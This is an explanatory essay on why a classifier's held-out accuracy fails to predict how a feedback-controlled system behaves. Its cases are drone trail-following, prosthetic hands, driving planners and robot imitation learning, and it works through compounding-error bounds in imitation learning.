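# Generalisation in closed-loop control: why a classifier's test accuracy does not show that the feedback system behaves well

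## What held-out accuracy measures, and what a feedback loop needs

Closed-loop control, or feedback control, means steering a machine by repeatedly measuring and correcting. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. This changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as a boiler, a car or a drone, the *plant*.

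In many newer machines the measurement is a camera image or a laser scan, and a classifier labels it before the machine acts. A classifier is a program, often a neural network, that assigns each input one label from a short list. Its builders fit it to labelled examples, then test it on others that they collected in the same way but kept out of training. The share of these that it labels correctly is its *held-out accuracy*. Machine-learning researchers say that a classifier generalises when it does about as well on new examples as on the ones it learned from, and they usually cite held-out accuracy as evidence. Some control researchers hold that a high score does not show that a car will stay in its lane or that a drone will miss the trees, and that generalisation needs a separate meaning for the system as a whole.

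### The loop, step by step

For example, a drone may have to follow a path. Its *state* is the numbers that determine how it will move next. In this example, they are its heading ψ relative to the path's direction and its sideways offset d from the centre line. One pass round the loop goes as follows.

1. The drone is in some state x = (ψ, d).
2. A sensor delivers a *measurement* y, such as an image. What it delivers depends on the state, so y = H(x), but nobody can write the map H down.
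3. The classifier C turns the measurement into a label b.
4. The label selects a control action u. In the simplest design each label has one fixed command.
5. The plant moves under that command, according to its dynamics ẋ = f(x, u), and arrives in a new state.
6. The sensor measures again, from the new state.

Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu call such an arrangement a *classifier-in-the-loop system* in *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control With Safety In Mind*. Traditional feedback control needs the state, such as a heading and an offset, which is difficult to extract from an image. A classifier can avoid this step, because it may be enough to recognise which of a few situations the machine is in. The equation y = H(x) requires the surroundings to stand still or change slowly, since otherwise the same state would give different measurements at different times.

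In their simulated example, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flies along a canyon with a scanner that returns 200 readings. It has three commands: forward at 0.5 metres per second, and turn left or turn right on the spot at 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) per second. While "forward" applies on a straight stretch, the heading ψ stays constant and the offset changes at the rate 0.5 sin ψ. So if the drone points 10 degrees off the path and the classifier outputs "forward", the drone moves about 9 centimetres sideways every second. After three seconds, the scanner is measuring the canyon from a place 26 centimetres further over, so the classifier's output has changed its own next input.

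Each state produces a measurement, and the classifier gives each measurement a label, so in effect every state has a label. The classifier therefore divides the plane of headings and offsets into regions, each with one command. The borders between regions are *switching surfaces*, where the control action jumps. Training the classifier determines where those borders lie.

Real designs vary step 4. In *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues ran their network 30 times a second on board a drone and used its probabilities instead of only the winning label. One part of their steering rule multiplies 10 degrees by the probability that the drone faces right minus the probability that it faces left. If the network outputs 70% for "right" and 10% for "left", that part turns the drone 6 degrees back to the left. The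 action then varies smoothly, though the network is still a classifier and is scored as one.

### A drone on a forest trail

Smolyanskiy and Poonawala both built on an earlier Swiss experiment. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails*, Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues (2016) trained a deep neural network to determine a forest trail's direction relative to the camera from a single image. The network's three possible outputs correspond to the commands turn left, go straight and turn right.

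The team labelled each forest photograph according to which camera took it, instead of labelling thousands by hand. According to Science News Explores' *Lost in the woods?*, a hiker wore three cameras on a headband, one facing forwards and the other two 30 degrees to either side, and took care to keep his head pointed along the trail. The left-hand camera recorded what a drone would see if it faced 30 degrees too far left, so the team labelled its images "turn right". They labelled images from the centre camera "go straight" and those from the right-hand camera "turn left". Several weeks of hiking produced eight hours of video over 7 kilometres of trail, and the team used more than 17,000 still images from it for training.

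On a trail absent from the training data, the network found the correct direction in 85% of cases, and people doing the same task managed 82%, the University of Zurich's news service reported (Huber, in *Drones Learn To Search Forest Trails for Lost People*). Random guessing among three equally common answers would be right a third of the time. The network's lead over humans means little because only two people took the test, and Giusti and colleagues claimed only comparable accuracy. Matching human accuracy on this task does not show that the network can keep a drone on a trail.

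The flights went less well. The team tested the drone on trails that had not been used for training, where it steered using its own camera. On wide trails it followed the path for a few hundred metres at a time, but on narrow ones it crashed where trees stood too close to the centre. Giusti told Science News Explores that the drone had not performed as well as in the laboratory. He blamed its camera, which took poorer images than the headband cameras, because the network had never trained on images like that.

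This is only limited evidence about feedback. The flight results are preliminary, according to the research paper's abstract, and neither news account gives a figure for the flights to compare with the 85%. The fault that Giusti named is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those met in operation. It could have been found without flying, by photographing a trail with the drone's own camera and scoring the network on the images. The narrow trails are more relevant to feedback. An image test gives the same credit for a correct label whether the nearest trunk is three metres or thirty centimetres away, but in flight the room for error depends on how far the drone has already strayed.

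### What a held-out test establishes

A held-out test is strong evidence within its limits, and we can calculate exactly how strong. The test inputs come from a distribution D, which in the Swiss case is roughly the views from a hiker's headband at three fixed angles. The classifier's *prediction error* on D is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a measurement drawn from D. The test estimates this probability, which no one can observe directly.

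Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the estimate can be off. If the tester draws n inputs from D independently of one another, and fixed the classifier before looking at any of them, then the probability that measured and true accuracy differ by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.0136 for n = 10,000. So with 10,000 independent labels, the true accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. For a measured accuracy of 85%, that range is 83.6% to 86.4%. The result doesn't depend on how the classifier works or what forests look like, so it applies equally to a deep network with ten million weights and a rule of thumb.

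This margin of error requires the test inputs to be independent and identically distributed (IID). Every input must come from the same source D, and no input may carry information about the next. Video fits the second condition poorly, because two frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, and a classifier that fails on one will very likely fail on the other. If 10,000 frames amount to only 100 distinct views, the margin grows tenfold, to about 14 percentage points. Careful testers therefore assign each trail entirely to training or to testing instead of shuffling frames between the two. When Smolyanskiy and colleagues reused the Swiss images, they used five trails for training and three others for testing.

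Even a perfect test of this kind measures accuracy only on inputs drawn from D. Testing on a million more headband images would shrink the margin of error to a fraction of a percentage point, but the accuracy on a drone's views from the edge of the trail would remain as uncertain as before.

### What a control engineer asks for

An engineer who has to approve the drone for flight wants to know about its *closed-loop behaviour*, the trajectories it follows when the classifier's outputs drive it. In the earlier paper *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control*, Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu (2019) list the properties they want to certify, all of which concern where the state goes over time.

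One such property is the stability of an equilibrium, a state in which the plant stays if nothing disturbs it. For the trail follower, the equilibrium is zero heading error and zero offset, with the drone moving straight along the path. It is stable if a drone that starts close to it remains close, and asymptotically stable if the drone also returns to it over time. A pendulum with some friction has an asymptotically stable equilibrium when it hangs straight down, while a pencil balanced on its point is in an unstable one.

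A drone with three fixed commands will tend to weave about the centre line without settling on it. The realistic requirement is that its tracking error, the distance from the intended path, eventually falls below a known limit and stays there. Control theorists call this ultimate boundedness.

Safety often means never leaving some region. A set of states is an *invariant set* if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. In the canyon example, Poonawala and colleagues chose the states with an offset of at most half a metre and a heading within 90 degrees of the path. The canyon floor is about a metre wide on average, so if this set is invariant, a drone that starts in it stays over the floor.

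When engineers cannot prove that much, they may settle for a low probability of failure. They then need a *closed-loop cost*, a number that scores a whole trajectory, such as 1 for a flight that ends in a crash and 0 for one that does not. The average cost over many flights is then the crash rate. Smolyanskiy and colleagues used a similar score, the percentage of flying time in which the human pilot did not have to take over to prevent a collision.

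The standard way to prove stability or invariance is to find a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V decreases over time at every state the plant can be in, except the equilibrium itself, then every trajectory approaches the equilibrium, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction until it hangs still. The engineer can therefore check one inequality at each state instead of computing infinitely many trajectories that never end.

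Consider only the canyon drone's heading, and suppose the classifier must choose left or right. Let V be the size of the heading error. V falls at 0.15 radians per second when the label is correct and rises at the same rate when it is wrong, so correct labels remove an error of 30 degrees in about three and a half seconds. The proof holds if the label is correct at every heading except zero.

Invariance requires only a weaker condition. If the safe set consists of the states where V is at most 1, then V must not increase on the edge of the set, where V equals 1, but it may increase inside the set. Classifiers add a complication because the command jumps at a switching surface. Poonawala and colleagues require that V not increase there under either of the neighbouring commands or any mixture of the two. They also widen each surface into a band, because a trained classifier's borders will never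 lie exactly where the designer drew them.

Held-out accuracy is an average over single inputs, so a classifier can score 99% while mislabelling every heading in some narrow range. The Lyapunov condition, by contrast, must hold at every state in a region. The crash rate is also an average, but over flights, and each flight involves many labels. At 30 classifications a second, a network produces 1,800 labels in a minute of flight, and one with 85% accuracy would get 270 of them wrong if its test accuracy carried over unchanged. Those errors might cause only a wobble if they were spread evenly, but 270 in a row would mean nine seconds of wrong commands.

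### Why the independence assumption fails

Poonawala and colleagues mainly argue that a classifier's test accuracy would not stay the same in a feedback loop, or at least that the test gives no reason to expect it to. They write that held-out error is meaningful when the same process generates each measurement independently. Once a classifier controls the plant, its predictions affect the plant's motion, and the IID assumption no longer holds.

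If the network mislabels frame 400 of the test video, frame 401 does not change, because the hiker recorded the video weeks earlier. If the network makes the same mistake in flight, the drone turns the wrong way, and the next image shows the forest from a heading the drone would not otherwise have had. If the network is weak at that heading, further errors become more likely. The inputs are no longer independent, since each depends on the outputs before it. They also no longer come from a common source D, because the mix of views that reaches the camera depends on which classifier is steering the drone. Two networks with identical test scores can send the drone to different parts of the trail and so receive different images.

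Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here because its conditions are not met, so the engineer cannot use it to infer from test accuracy how the classifier will perform in the loop. Poonawala and colleagues observe that most builders of such systems report a good error estimate and then show by experiment that the machine behaves suitably, as Giusti's team did with its flights. Such a demonstration is evidence about the loop, but only for the trails and conditions tested.

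Accuracy is still useful, and a drone whose classifier scored 85% on headband images may fly perfectly well, though the score does not guarantee it. If a classifier gave the intended label in every state the plant can reach, the drone would move exactly as the designer's switching rule prescribes. That rule could still be a poor one, since accuracy measures agreement with the labels and the labels may leave something out. For instance, three heading labels include no command for a drone that flies parallel to the trail but too near its edge.

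The critics' own methods still use accuracy. In the 2019 paper, Poonawala and colleagues warn that a low training loss (the penalty for wrong labels that training is meant to reduce) may not indicate how the closed loop behaves. But they still minimise the sum of that loss and a control term, with constraints on which classifiers are admissible. In the later canyon study, the classifier must label every training state correctly and also keep the drone inside the invariant set.

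## Measured cases where accuracy and closed-loop behaviour part

Even without a guarantee, engineers could choose controllers by test score if the classifier with the best score were usually the best controller. Researchers have checked whether it is by scoring several learned controllers offline, on recorded data, and then letting each one control a real or simulated machine.

Offline and closed-loop results can disagree to different degrees. If every controller scores 20 points lower in the loop than on recorded data, the offline scores overstate performance but still rank the controllers correctly. If the two scores correlate only weakly, a better offline score is poor evidence of a better controller. A reversed ranking is worse, because choosing by offline score then selects the controller that does worse in the loop. A single reversed pair means little, though, since a weak correlation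 produces many of them by chance.

Some of the studies concern regressors, which output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a label. Their offline score is usually an average error, so lower is better. These results carry over only loosely to classifiers, because a regressor makes small errors on almost every input, while a classifier's mistake is to output a different command.

### Prosthetic hands

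Much of the evidence about classifiers comes from powered prosthetic hands. In myoelectric control, electrodes on the forearm record the muscles' electrical activity, and a classifier labels each fraction of a second of signal with a movement such as "open hand". The motors carry out the movement, and the user sees the result and adjusts the next contraction, so the user closes the feedback loop. In the usual offline test, the prosthesis does not move. People contract their muscles when prompted, and the tester scores the classifier on part of the recording.

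Ortiz Catalan, Rouhani and colleagues (2015), in *Offline Accuracy*, compared several offline measures with real-time decoding, meaning the classifier's performance on live signals, and found that none predicted it. They also found that a common way of calculating accuracy inflates the result, because it treats every movement as a separate yes-or-no question and the correct answer is nearly always "no". Suppose there are ten movements and a classifier picks the wrong one every time. It is wrong about the movement it picked and the one it missed but right about the other eight, so its accuracy is 80%, although the hand never does what the user wants. They recommend also reporting precision (how often a label is right when the classifier gives it) and recall (how many instances of a movement the classifier catches), but these did not predict real-time decoding either.

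Three classifiers were tested on *BioPatRec*, a software platform for research on artificial limbs. On movements that users completed, their accuracy averaged 91.2% offline and 65.3% in real time.

*Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition* (Abbaspour, Naber and colleagues, 2021) used the same platform to compare nine classifiers. Fifteen able-bodied people each made ten hand and wrist movements. In the real-time test, a movement counted as complete if the classifier output the right label 20 times within ten seconds. Six of the nine classifiers scored as follows.

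| Classifier | Offline accuracy | Real-time accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 97.9% | 69.3% |
| Maximum likelihood estimation | 97.0% | 68.4% |
| Decision tree | 92.2% | 59.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 91.7% | 69.8% |
| Support vector machine | 84.8% | 43.0% |
| Regulatory feedback network | 81.0% | 60.9% |

The other three did worse offline than any of these, and their real-time accuracy ranged from 33.3% to 47.6%.

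Some pairs of classifiers ranked in a different order offline than in real time. The support vector machine was about four points ahead of the regulatory feedback network offline but 18 points behind it in real time. Only the real-time difference was statistically significant, so this is not a firm reversal. The overall order was fairly similar in the two tests, with a Spearman's rank correlation of about 0.8 for these nine averages, where 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means the reverse order. An engineer who chose by offline accuracy would have picked linear discriminant analysis, which was half a point below the best classifier in real time.

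Only part of the 28-point drop from the best offline figure to the best real-time figure is due to the loop. Each classifier worked on 200-millisecond windows that began 50 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared three-quarters of their signal. The researchers split these windows at random between training and test sets, which probably raised the offline scores, as with shuffled video frames. In the live test, people could see the classifier's output and may have changed their posture or the strength of their contractions in response.

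The completion rates are more worrying than the averages. The classifier produced a label every 50 milliseconds, or about 200 in ten seconds, and only 20 had to be right to complete a movement. Even with linear discriminant analysis, which had 97.9% offline accuracy, people completed only 71.3% of movements. In more than a quarter of attempts, then, the classifier got fewer than 20 labels right, so its errors must have been heavily concentrated in particular attempts. Abbaspour and colleagues left incomplete movements out of the real-time accuracies, so those figures do not reflect these failures.

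#### Differences between users

Offline accuracy has been a worse predictor of which users will control their hand well. In *Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics* (2017), Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues gave seven men with forearm amputations the same model of prosthetic hand and the same type of classifier. To make the offline test realistic, they recorded signals while the men wore the prosthesis, trained the classifier on one arm position and tested it on two others. The men then took two clinical tests. The Southampton Hand Assessment Protocol consists of 26 tasks and gives a score from 0 to 100, mainly for speed. The box and blocks test counts how many wooden blocks a person can move over a barrier, usually in one minute.

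Two men with classifier accuracies between 70% and 75% scored 27 and 47 on the Southampton test. Two others both scored just under 40, although accuracy was below 70% for one and above 85% for the other. The number of blocks the men moved in the block test had almost no association with accuracy. On the three hand movements that this test mainly requires, the classifier was right 89% of the time for one man, who moved 5 blocks, and 79% of the time for another, who moved 12.

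Vujaklija and colleagues offer these results as an illustration, and seven people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The men also differed in ways unrelated to the classifier, such as practice and the fit of the socket. A better classifier could therefore still help each of them, even though the correlation across users is weak. Their other finding is harder to dismiss. When they repeated the offline test in the usual laboratory way, without the prosthesis and with the arm in one position, accuracy averaged over 90%. Yet most of the men could not finish the clinical tests with the resulting system until it was retrained, because the weight of the prosthesis and the pressure of its socket had changed the signals. As with the Swiss drone's camera, a better offline recording could have revealed this distribution shift.

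#### Movements that the offline test leaves out

Offline tests also tend to omit the moments when a user changes from one movement to another. In *Analyzing the Impact of Class Transitions*, Tallam Puranam Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme (2024) asked ten able-bodied people to switch directly between seven classes of contraction every three seconds, covering all 42 possible changes. They ran six classifiers on the recordings and measured how long each took to settle on the new label after each change and how much its output flickered before settling.

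The six classifiers had almost identical offline performance, but linear discriminant analysis was consistently better than the other conventional classifiers, both while people held a contraction and while they changed to another. Offline training scores correlated with performance during held contractions but not during changes. People change movements all the time when using a hand, so a test of held contractions alone leaves out part of that use.

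The participants received no feedback, so this was not a closed-loop experiment. The researchers had good reason to choose this design, because in a live test the user's signals depend on which classifier is running, and a recording made with one classifier cannot be used to evaluate another. Their method allows a fair comparison on identical data but leaves out the user's reactions.

#### Lower accuracy with better control

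Several changes to the training procedure have lowered offline accuracy and improved control. Tallam Puranam Raghu and colleagues cite earlier work on ramp contractions, in which the user starts from rest and gradually tightens the muscle. Training on these contractions gave a more usable controller but a lower offline score than training on steady ones. One likely reason is that weak and half-formed contractions are harder to label but are common in real use.

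In *Context Informed Incremental Learning Improves Myoelectric Control Performance* (2025), people handled objects in virtual reality while the classifier adapted to them, guided by the task. Afterwards, the classifier's offline accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 79.6% after the comparison session, but users finished tasks faster and reported a lower workload. The six-point difference is small compared with the variation between people (standard deviation about 15 points). The paper also concludes that the method's efficiency and objective performance need further work.

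*Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compares classifiers calibrated on the user's own muscle signals with classifiers that need no data from the user. The calibration-free classifiers had lower offline accuracy but produced steadier trajectories. Offline accuracy did not predict how many tasks people completed, whether across controllers, within one participant or across participants.

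The paper attributes the inverse relation to calibration, not accuracy. Calibrated controllers had both higher accuracy and less steady trajectories, so pooling the two groups produces a negative correlation even if accuracy has no effect. Within the calibration-free group, the accuracies were too close together to show whether a more accurate classifier would have done better. The result therefore does not show that accuracy harms control. It is a reason not to use accuracy to choose between different training procedures, but it leaves open whether accuracy can rank classifiers trained in the same way.

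#### Better offline measures, and users who compensate

Other offline measures may predict online use better than accuracy does. *A Multi-Variate Approach to Predicting Myoelectric Control Usability* compares 32 measures of the training data with six aspects of online use. Classification accuracy was a poor indicator. The best single predictor of throughput, which combines speed and precision, was feature efficiency, a measure of how well individual features of the signal separate the movements. Two other measures, the spread of the data for each movement and the average strength of the signal, did much better in combination. Together they raised the predicted R², an estimate of how much of the variation the model would explain in new data, by 166%.

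With 32 measures and six outcomes, there are 192 pairs, and some will correlate by chance. The study is exploratory, so the measures it selected need to be confirmed on new users. Even so, it suggests that recorded data can contain information about closed-loop performance that classification accuracy does not capture.

The user may be one reason why accuracy predicts so little. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control* describes an earlier comparison of three regression algorithms, which found little correlation between offline and online performance. Everyone in that comparison controlled the device well online, including people whose offline score was below 40%. Online control was therefore better than the offline scores suggested, the opposite of what Abbaspour's team found. A person who sees a cursor or a hand drift can correct it, and small errors then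 do not matter. *Human-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Control of an Arm-Support Robot* makes a similar point about small mistakes, and adds that people whose muscle coordination was damaged by a stroke may be less able to make such corrections. An autonomous drone or car has no user to compensate for the classifier, so we cannot infer from the prosthetics results how large the gap would be for one.

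### Driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) trained networks to produce driving commands from camera images. The networks were regressors, so the researchers measured their offline error on recorded drives, then let them drive in a simulator with no human correcting them. Offline error did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and two networks with identical error could drive very differently.

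The correlation was weak but not systematically reversed, and Codevilla and colleagues found that they could strengthen it considerably by choosing more suitable validation data and error measures. Their results count against the standard offline test, but they don't rule out a useful one.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner and colleagues (2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for planners, which output the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. The open-loop score measures how closely this path matches the one a human driver took in a recording. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the planner's output and is assessed on measures such as collisions and progress. A simple neural regressor that ignored all other traffic ranked first in open loop but drove poorly in closed loop, while a planner built from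 hand-written rules ranked first in closed loop despite a low open-loop score.

A planner that ignores traffic can plausibly do well on recordings, because a car usually continues much as it has been moving and the recorded driver has already avoided every collision. The comparison is also between a learned planner and one that is not learned. Like the calibration study, it shows that an offline score can mislead across families of methods, which is a stronger failure than misranking two networks of the same design.

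### Robot arms

Researchers who train robot arms by imitation face the same problem when choosing which version of a network to keep. The network learns from human demonstrations to output continuous movement commands, so it is closer to a regressor than to a classifier. Its validation loss is its error on demonstrations kept out of training. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced the robomimic benchmark, Mandlekar and colleagues (2021) found that the version with the lowest validation loss could succeed at the task far less often than the best version from the same training run. Both versions share the same data and network design, so differences between methods cannot explain the result.

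Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, examined a different offline measure, sensitivity to errors in the robot's perception. He used two simulated robomimic tasks, picking up and placing a can and fitting a nut, and trained two kinds of continuous-action network on 200 demonstrations of each task. The networks were a multilayer perceptron and a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. Before training, he added random errors to the object's recorded position, a common way to make a robot less dependent on an imperfect sensor.

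The networks did learn to discount the sensor. The human demonstrators had steered towards the object, so the position of the arm was itself a clue to where the object was. A trained network combines this clue with the reading, and the weight α that it gives the reading is approximately

α = V / (V + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the sensor noise and V is the variance of the error in the clue. For the diffusion policy on the can task, the clue behaves as if its typical error were about 6.9 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of noise in training, α is therefore 47.6 / (47.6 + 144), or about 0.25. If someone shifts the reading by 10 millimetres while holding the arm's recorded position fixed, the network's estimate of the can's position moves by only 2.5 millimetres.

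The robustness that a low α suggested offline was lost in closed loop. When the reading was off by a constant 10 millimetres throughout an attempt, all 24 noise-trained networks shifted their aim by more than α implied. Fifteen of them met the conditions for a clear test, and eight of those followed the false reading almost completely. During training, a human who could see the object had steered the arm, so the arm's position gave independent evidence of where the object was. That evidence was lost when the network steered the arm towards the false position. The other seven networks followed the false reading only in part. Three of these were perceptrons, and Malili found that they responded just as sluggishly when he moved the real object, so they had gained no useful protection.

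The diffusion policies with the lowest α also failed most often, even with perfect sensor readings.

| Noise added in training | Weight on the reading, α | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

Across these six configurations, success rose with sensitivity without exception. The rank correlation between α and success was 0.93 for the diffusion policies across both tasks, but only 0.34 for the perceptrons. Malili noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. Sensitivity is also not the same as held-out error, so the table does not show that more accurate networks fail more often.

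He then used the same pattern to predict success rates at the 9 and 18 millimetre noise levels. Before running any attempts at those levels, he measured α for the new networks and read the expected rates off a curve fitted to the four other levels. The predicted rates were 76.0% and 40.2%. In 120 attempts at each level, the networks succeeded 91 and 45 times, or 75.8% and 37.5%. He had registered the prediction rules in advance, so he could not have chosen a flattering analysis afterwards.

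This is good evidence that an offline measurement can predict closed-loop success, but only under limited conditions. The curve came from closed-loop trials of other networks on the same task, so the offline measurement replaced new trials only after earlier ones had calibrated it. The amount of training noise predicted success equally well, with predictions of 74.7% and 39.7%, so the experiment cannot show that α is the cause. The results also come from simulation with artificial noise and only two training runs per configuration.

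### Controllers trained to copy an optimal one

In the cases so far, a poor sensor or an unusual image might have caused the failure in the loop. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) ruled this out in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* by giving their networks the exact state. A numerical method computed the best control action at many states, and the networks, which were regressors, learned to reproduce those actions.

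The plant was a simulated system with 64 state variables and two control inputs, derived from an equation similar to those for fluid flow, and it is unstable without control. The researchers trained each network design ten times on each of five dataset sizes (8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 trajectories), which gave 50 networks per design with a wide range of accuracies. They measured test error on 66,060 states from 400 new trajectories. They then ran each network in closed loop from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region, where control is harder.

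Standard networks needed high test accuracy to stabilise the system, and stability improved with accuracy on average, but some very accurate networks still failed. Among the networks that did stabilise the system, the more accurate ones clearly had lower closed-loop costs. In these experiments, test error was therefore useful for comparing controllers already known to be stable, but unreliable for determining whether a controller was stable. An engineer needs to establish stability first, because an unstable controller's closed-loop cost can grow without limit.

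High accuracy was not necessary for stability either. The researchers also built networks around a linear quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller that works well near the target state. They added the network's output to the regulator's and subtracted a constant so that the target was always an equilibrium. All 100 networks of the two new designs, including those with very low test accuracy, stabilised the system from every starting state. This shows that accuracy and stability are separate more directly than a correlation could, because changing the controller's structure secured stability without requiring a small test error.

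In a second study, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022) repeated the comparison with further designs. The new networks had about the same test accuracy as standard ones, but all of them stabilised the system in every simulated run, while only the most accurate standard networks did. The researchers also trained standard networks to fly a simulated fixed-wing drone, and a surprisingly large fraction failed to stabilise it despite good accuracy. In one failed flight, the drone followed the optimal trajectory closely for a while, then suddenly became unstable and eventually settled into the wrong steady state.

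## How the loop changes the inputs the classifier receives

The fixed-wing drone that settled into the wrong steady state had exact readings of its own state, so a poor sensor did not cause its failure. A controller can also fail because its own mistakes carry the plant to states that rarely appear in its training data. This distribution shift is harder to find in advance than the one Giusti blamed on his drone's camera, because his team would have to know what mistakes the classifier makes before they could photograph the views those mistakes lead to.

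### How one mistake leads to another

The Swiss hiker who recorded the training images stayed on the trail, so the network has few examples of the view from the trail's edge. If a wrong label moves the drone to the edge, the next label is more likely to be wrong, and another wrong label moves the drone even further from the middle of the trail.

In a simple model, the time the drone spends off the path depends heavily on how the classifier labels views from off the path. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of views from the path, any wrong label puts the drone off the path, and one correct label brings it back. The expected time off the path is then as follows.

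| Chance of a correct label when off the path | Steps off the path, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 0% | 37 |

All four classifiers would score 99% on held-out images from the path, since none of those images shows a view from off it.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. In imitation learning, a program learns to control a machine by copying an expert, such as a human pilot or a slow but accurate planning algorithm. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. A classifier with one command per label is a policy with discrete actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the policy to recorded pairs of states and expert actions by ordinary supervised learning.

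Suppose the policy departs from the expert's action with probability e, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²e. The following proof covers an expert that always takes the same action in the same state.

1. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_T be the error probabilities at each step of the expert's trajectory. Their average is e, so they add up to Te.
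2. Start the policy and the expert in the same state, with the same disturbances. Until the policy makes its first error, both are in the same state at every step.
3. The first error therefore happens in a state that the expert also reaches, and the probability that it happens at step t is at most e_t.
4. Assume the worst afterwards, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. An error at step t then adds at most T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
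5. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T²e.

For T = 100 and e = 0.01, the bound is 100. This is also the largest cost that 100 steps can have, so 99% accuracy on the expert's states does not guarantee a lower cost. If the policy recovered immediately from every error and kept its 1% error rate, the extra cost would be 1. Guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 1 without assuming any recovery requires e to be at most 1/T², which is one wrong label in 10,000 when T = 100. A minute of flight has 1,800 labels, so the limit is one wrong label in 3.24 million.

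The bound overestimates the cost when errors are spread evenly. In the last row of the table, the error rate is constant, there is no recovery, and the cost is 37. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also uses a learner that cannot recover from its first error to explain the quadratic growth.

#### An example that reaches the bound

For example, an expert might fly through a canyon that forks at the start, always taking the left-hand branch. The right-hand branch is too narrow to turn round in, and every step there adds a penalty of 1. A classifier that labels every view in the left-hand branch correctly but always chooses the right-hand branch at the fork makes one error on the expert's 100 views, so its accuracy is 99%. When it controls the flight, it enters the right-hand branch, cannot turn back, and incurs the full penalty of 100.

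The growth is quadratic because two effects multiply. Doubling the length of a flight halves the fork's share of the images, so the same average error rate e allows twice the error rate at the fork. It also doubles the cost of a wrong turn. With e = 0.001, the classifier can take the wrong branch 10% of the time in a 100-step flight, and the expected cost of wrong turns is 10. In a 200-step flight, it can do so 20% of the time, and the expected cost is 40.

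*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) reports that the 2010 paper's example has a total cost of (1 − eT)J* + T²e, where J* is the expert's cost. The fork gives the same formula, since the total cost is J* when the classifier turns left and T when it turns right.

They also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) that involves no machine. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In the test it receives the correct previous item and errs with probability e, but in use it receives its own previous output. The expected number of errors over T items is then

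T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and e = 0.01, the formula gives about 29 expected wrong outputs, while multiplying the test error by T gives 1. The formula applies to a two-symbol sequence in which one error reverses every later output until a second error reverses them back.

#### Measuring error on the policy's own states

Ross and colleagues prove a second bound that instead uses e′, the policy's error probability in the states that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTe′. If the expert can undo any mistake within a step or two, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most linearly with T. At the fork, u is as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

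A held-out test on expert data measures neither e′ nor u. They also need different remedies. Extra training data can lower e′, and Ross and colleagues' DAgger method collects it by asking the expert to label the states the policy reaches. No amount of labelling helps in the narrow branch. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* therefore concludes that methods that query an expert cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case.

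The fork shows that the T²e bound cannot be improved when only e is known, but not that every training method must produce such a bad classifier. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), for instance, considers learners that are given the plant's dynamics and can use them along with the demonstrations.

### Errors per trajectory instead of errors per label

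Let p be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once while following the expert's trajectory. By the argument above, the extra cost is at most Tp. An engineer who knows only e must allow that p could be as large as Te, which makes the bound T²e again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which training makes p small, however long the trajectory. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives a short version of the argument.

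Training must minimise the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expert's action. The sum of this loss over a trajectory is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

Suppose the expert is deterministic, the data are n independent trajectories, and the learner chooses among M policies, one of which matches the expert exactly. Then p is at most of order (log M)/n, which does not contain T. The extra cost is at most of order T(log M)/n, and it grows with T only because a longer flight can accumulate more cost. If a crash costs 1 and any other flight costs 0, the extra cost is at most of order (log M)/n, whatever the length of the flight.

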